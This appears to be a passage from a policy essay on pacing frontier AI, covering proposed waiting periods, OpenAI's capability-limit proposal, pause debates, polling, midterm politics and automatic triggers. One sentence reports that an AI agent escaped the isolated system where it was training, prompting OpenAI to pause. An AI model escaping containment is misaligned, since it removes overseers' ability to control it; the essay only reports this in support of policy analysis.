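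Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland gave estimates for the earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Superintelligence |
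|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The total delay can exceed the waiting period because each late model also delays work on the next one. But the delays don't add up in full, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice the model's estimate, and Häggström considers even a much longer delay inadequate.

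These estimates share the weaknesses of the AI Futures Model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could use minor updates immediately would lose less time. Even so, these delays are much shorter than Amodei aimed for. Gould and Bostock point out that he hoped pacing might provide an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

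On the same day, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated system where it was training.

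The proposal doesn't include an initial limit, an inspector or a penalty. Its suggested measure, perplexity, tracks how well a model predicts text and would miss much of the progress from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would not have distinguished OpenAI's GPT-4o from o3, though o3 was far more capable.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Because experiments need computing power, a cap would slow the feedback loop directly, and nobody would have to agree on how capable or safe a model is. It would also slow harmless research, and inspectors would have to tell research apart from ordinary use of the same chips.

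### For and against an international pause

Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, US companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. By Amodei's figures, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they couldn't slow down for years by themselves without losing the lead.

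Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from AI, especially in medicine. He also believes companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. His plan relies on independent evaluators inside companies, rules on the pace of development in democracies, and talks with China alongside continued controls on chip exports.

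Proposed responses differ most in how long they assume safety work will take. If one extra year is enough, the US lead over China might just provide it, and a treaty would be useful but not essential. Ten years would require an agreement that includes China. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. The US and China have made a start by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but verifying that neither country is secretly automating AI research would require far more access than a hotline provides.

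Many people at AI companies want governments to have the option of slowing AI development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories argue that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and the international tools they ask for would be useful even if a pause proved unnecessary.

A company's public commitment to slow down is weak evidence that it is making a sacrifice. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm.

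### What voters might accept

Polling suggests that most Americans want slower AI development. In an October poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, which is the main reason President Trump gives for opposing a slowdown.

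Support for outside supervision is even broader. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Lifland's.

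There is less agreement about the economy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help economic growth but not jobs. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies, including wage insurance, taxes on AI and a public wealth fund, and CSAIP sees no consensus about which ones the country needs. Its survey gave people arguments for and against, so the answers are more useful than answers to a bare question. Even so, people give up nothing by saying yes in a poll, and support for slowing AI could fall if doing so delayed a cancer treatment or reduced people's pensions.

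Votes are better evidence. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in 40 of 41 votes in November. Those voters accepted that their area might lose investment, though many may have cared more about electricity bills than about superintelligence. Gage also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races. Both the poll and Hashim can be right, since people may care about an issue without changing which party they vote for.

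Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on AI in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. On Hashim's early count, the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. However, Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators, so at least 11 Republicans would have to defy the president. Hashim thinks Trump might sign after such a heavy defeat, but admits that nothing about this is certain.

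Even a law passed quickly might take effect too late. If Congress passed one in April 2027 and an agency needed nine months to write the rules and hire staff, companies would first have to comply in January 2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR. States could act sooner in some areas. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further, and he opposes letting companies escape liability just by complying with it.

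### Acting at 10% and at 50%

Governments can't wait for forecasters to agree. Suppose a measure costs C, and starting it now instead of waiting for clear signs would avoid extra harm D if a transition came. A government that waits pays C only if the transition comes. If the chance of a transition by 2028 is p, the expected gain from acting now is:

p × D − (1 − p) × C

At a 10% chance of a sudden jump, acting now is worthwhile if the harm it would avoid exceeds nine times its cost. At 50%, the avoided harm only has to exceed the cost. The figures in this table are invented and are in billions of dollars.

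| Measure | Cost | Extra harm avoided | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernise benefit payments | 2 | 50 | +3.2 | +24 |
| Set up large-scale income insurance | 50 | 150 | −30 | +50 |
| Retrain 4 million people for jobs that may not last | 50 | 30 | −42 | −10 |

With these numbers, people who disagree about 2027 should still agree to fix the payment system and avoid the retraining scheme. Their disagreement matters only for the insurance.

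The calculation is less helpful for a pause, because people disagree about D even more than about p. Someone who accepted Christiano's 50% chance of disaster but gave a transition only a 10% chance would still estimate a 5% chance of disaster by 2028, and could reasonably give up a great deal to reduce it. Someone who thinks a pause would let a more reckless developer take the lead would give D a negative value, and so would oppose a pause whatever the value of p.

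Waiting also makes sense only if a government can respond faster than the transition happens. A government with a working payment system can wait for job losses before it sends money. But inspection of AI companies or an agreement with China would take years to set up, so that work has to start while the evidence is still unclear.

### Automatic triggers

Governments can also decide in advance how to respond if certain signs appear. In the US, for example, states can already extend unemployment benefits once unemployment passes a set level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

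In the earlier example, losing a fifth of cognitive jobs over two years would set off Sahm's trigger in about three months. Losing them over ten years would raise unemployment by only about half a point in total, so the trigger might never go off. The trigger would also miss people who give up looking for work. The employment rate of people in their early twenties would probably be a better early sign, since the losses so far have appeared in that group.

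Triggers make it easier for people with different forecasts to agree on a response. Suppose a set of indicators has an 80% chance of going off before a transition and a 10% chance of going off if none is coming. If it goes off, someone who gave a transition a 10% chance should raise that to 47%, and someone who gave it a 50% chance should raise that to 89%. The sceptic would then also support the insurance in the table, and could agree today to do so if the indicators go off, without accepting anyone else's forecast.

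Triggers based on AI capability are harder to design. Nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to apply Anthropic's own threshold of a twofold speedup, for example, and the company being measured holds most of the data. A better trigger would combine several indicators measured by outside evaluators, such as agents' success rates on real research tasks at several companies. Small changes in these indicators would have small consequences, so an error near a threshold would do limited damage. At one level, for instance, a company might have to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, and at the next level, 90 days.

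### The cost of a false alarm

Preparing for a transition that never comes would waste money and could do more lasting harm. Strict testing rules might protect large AI companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. Slower development would delay new medicines, and some patients would die waiting for them. People who heard one false alarm might also ignore the next warning.

Governments can keep many of these costs down. They can start with measures that are useful anyway, such as better payment systems, which would help in any recession, and wage insurance, which has paid for itself on a small scale. They can delay expensive measures until a trigger is met, and set expiry dates on emergency rules so that Congress has to vote to keep them. A long pause would still be expensive, and its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies the cost. They may never be able to prove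 it, because a pause that prevented a disaster would look afterwards much like a response to a false alarm.
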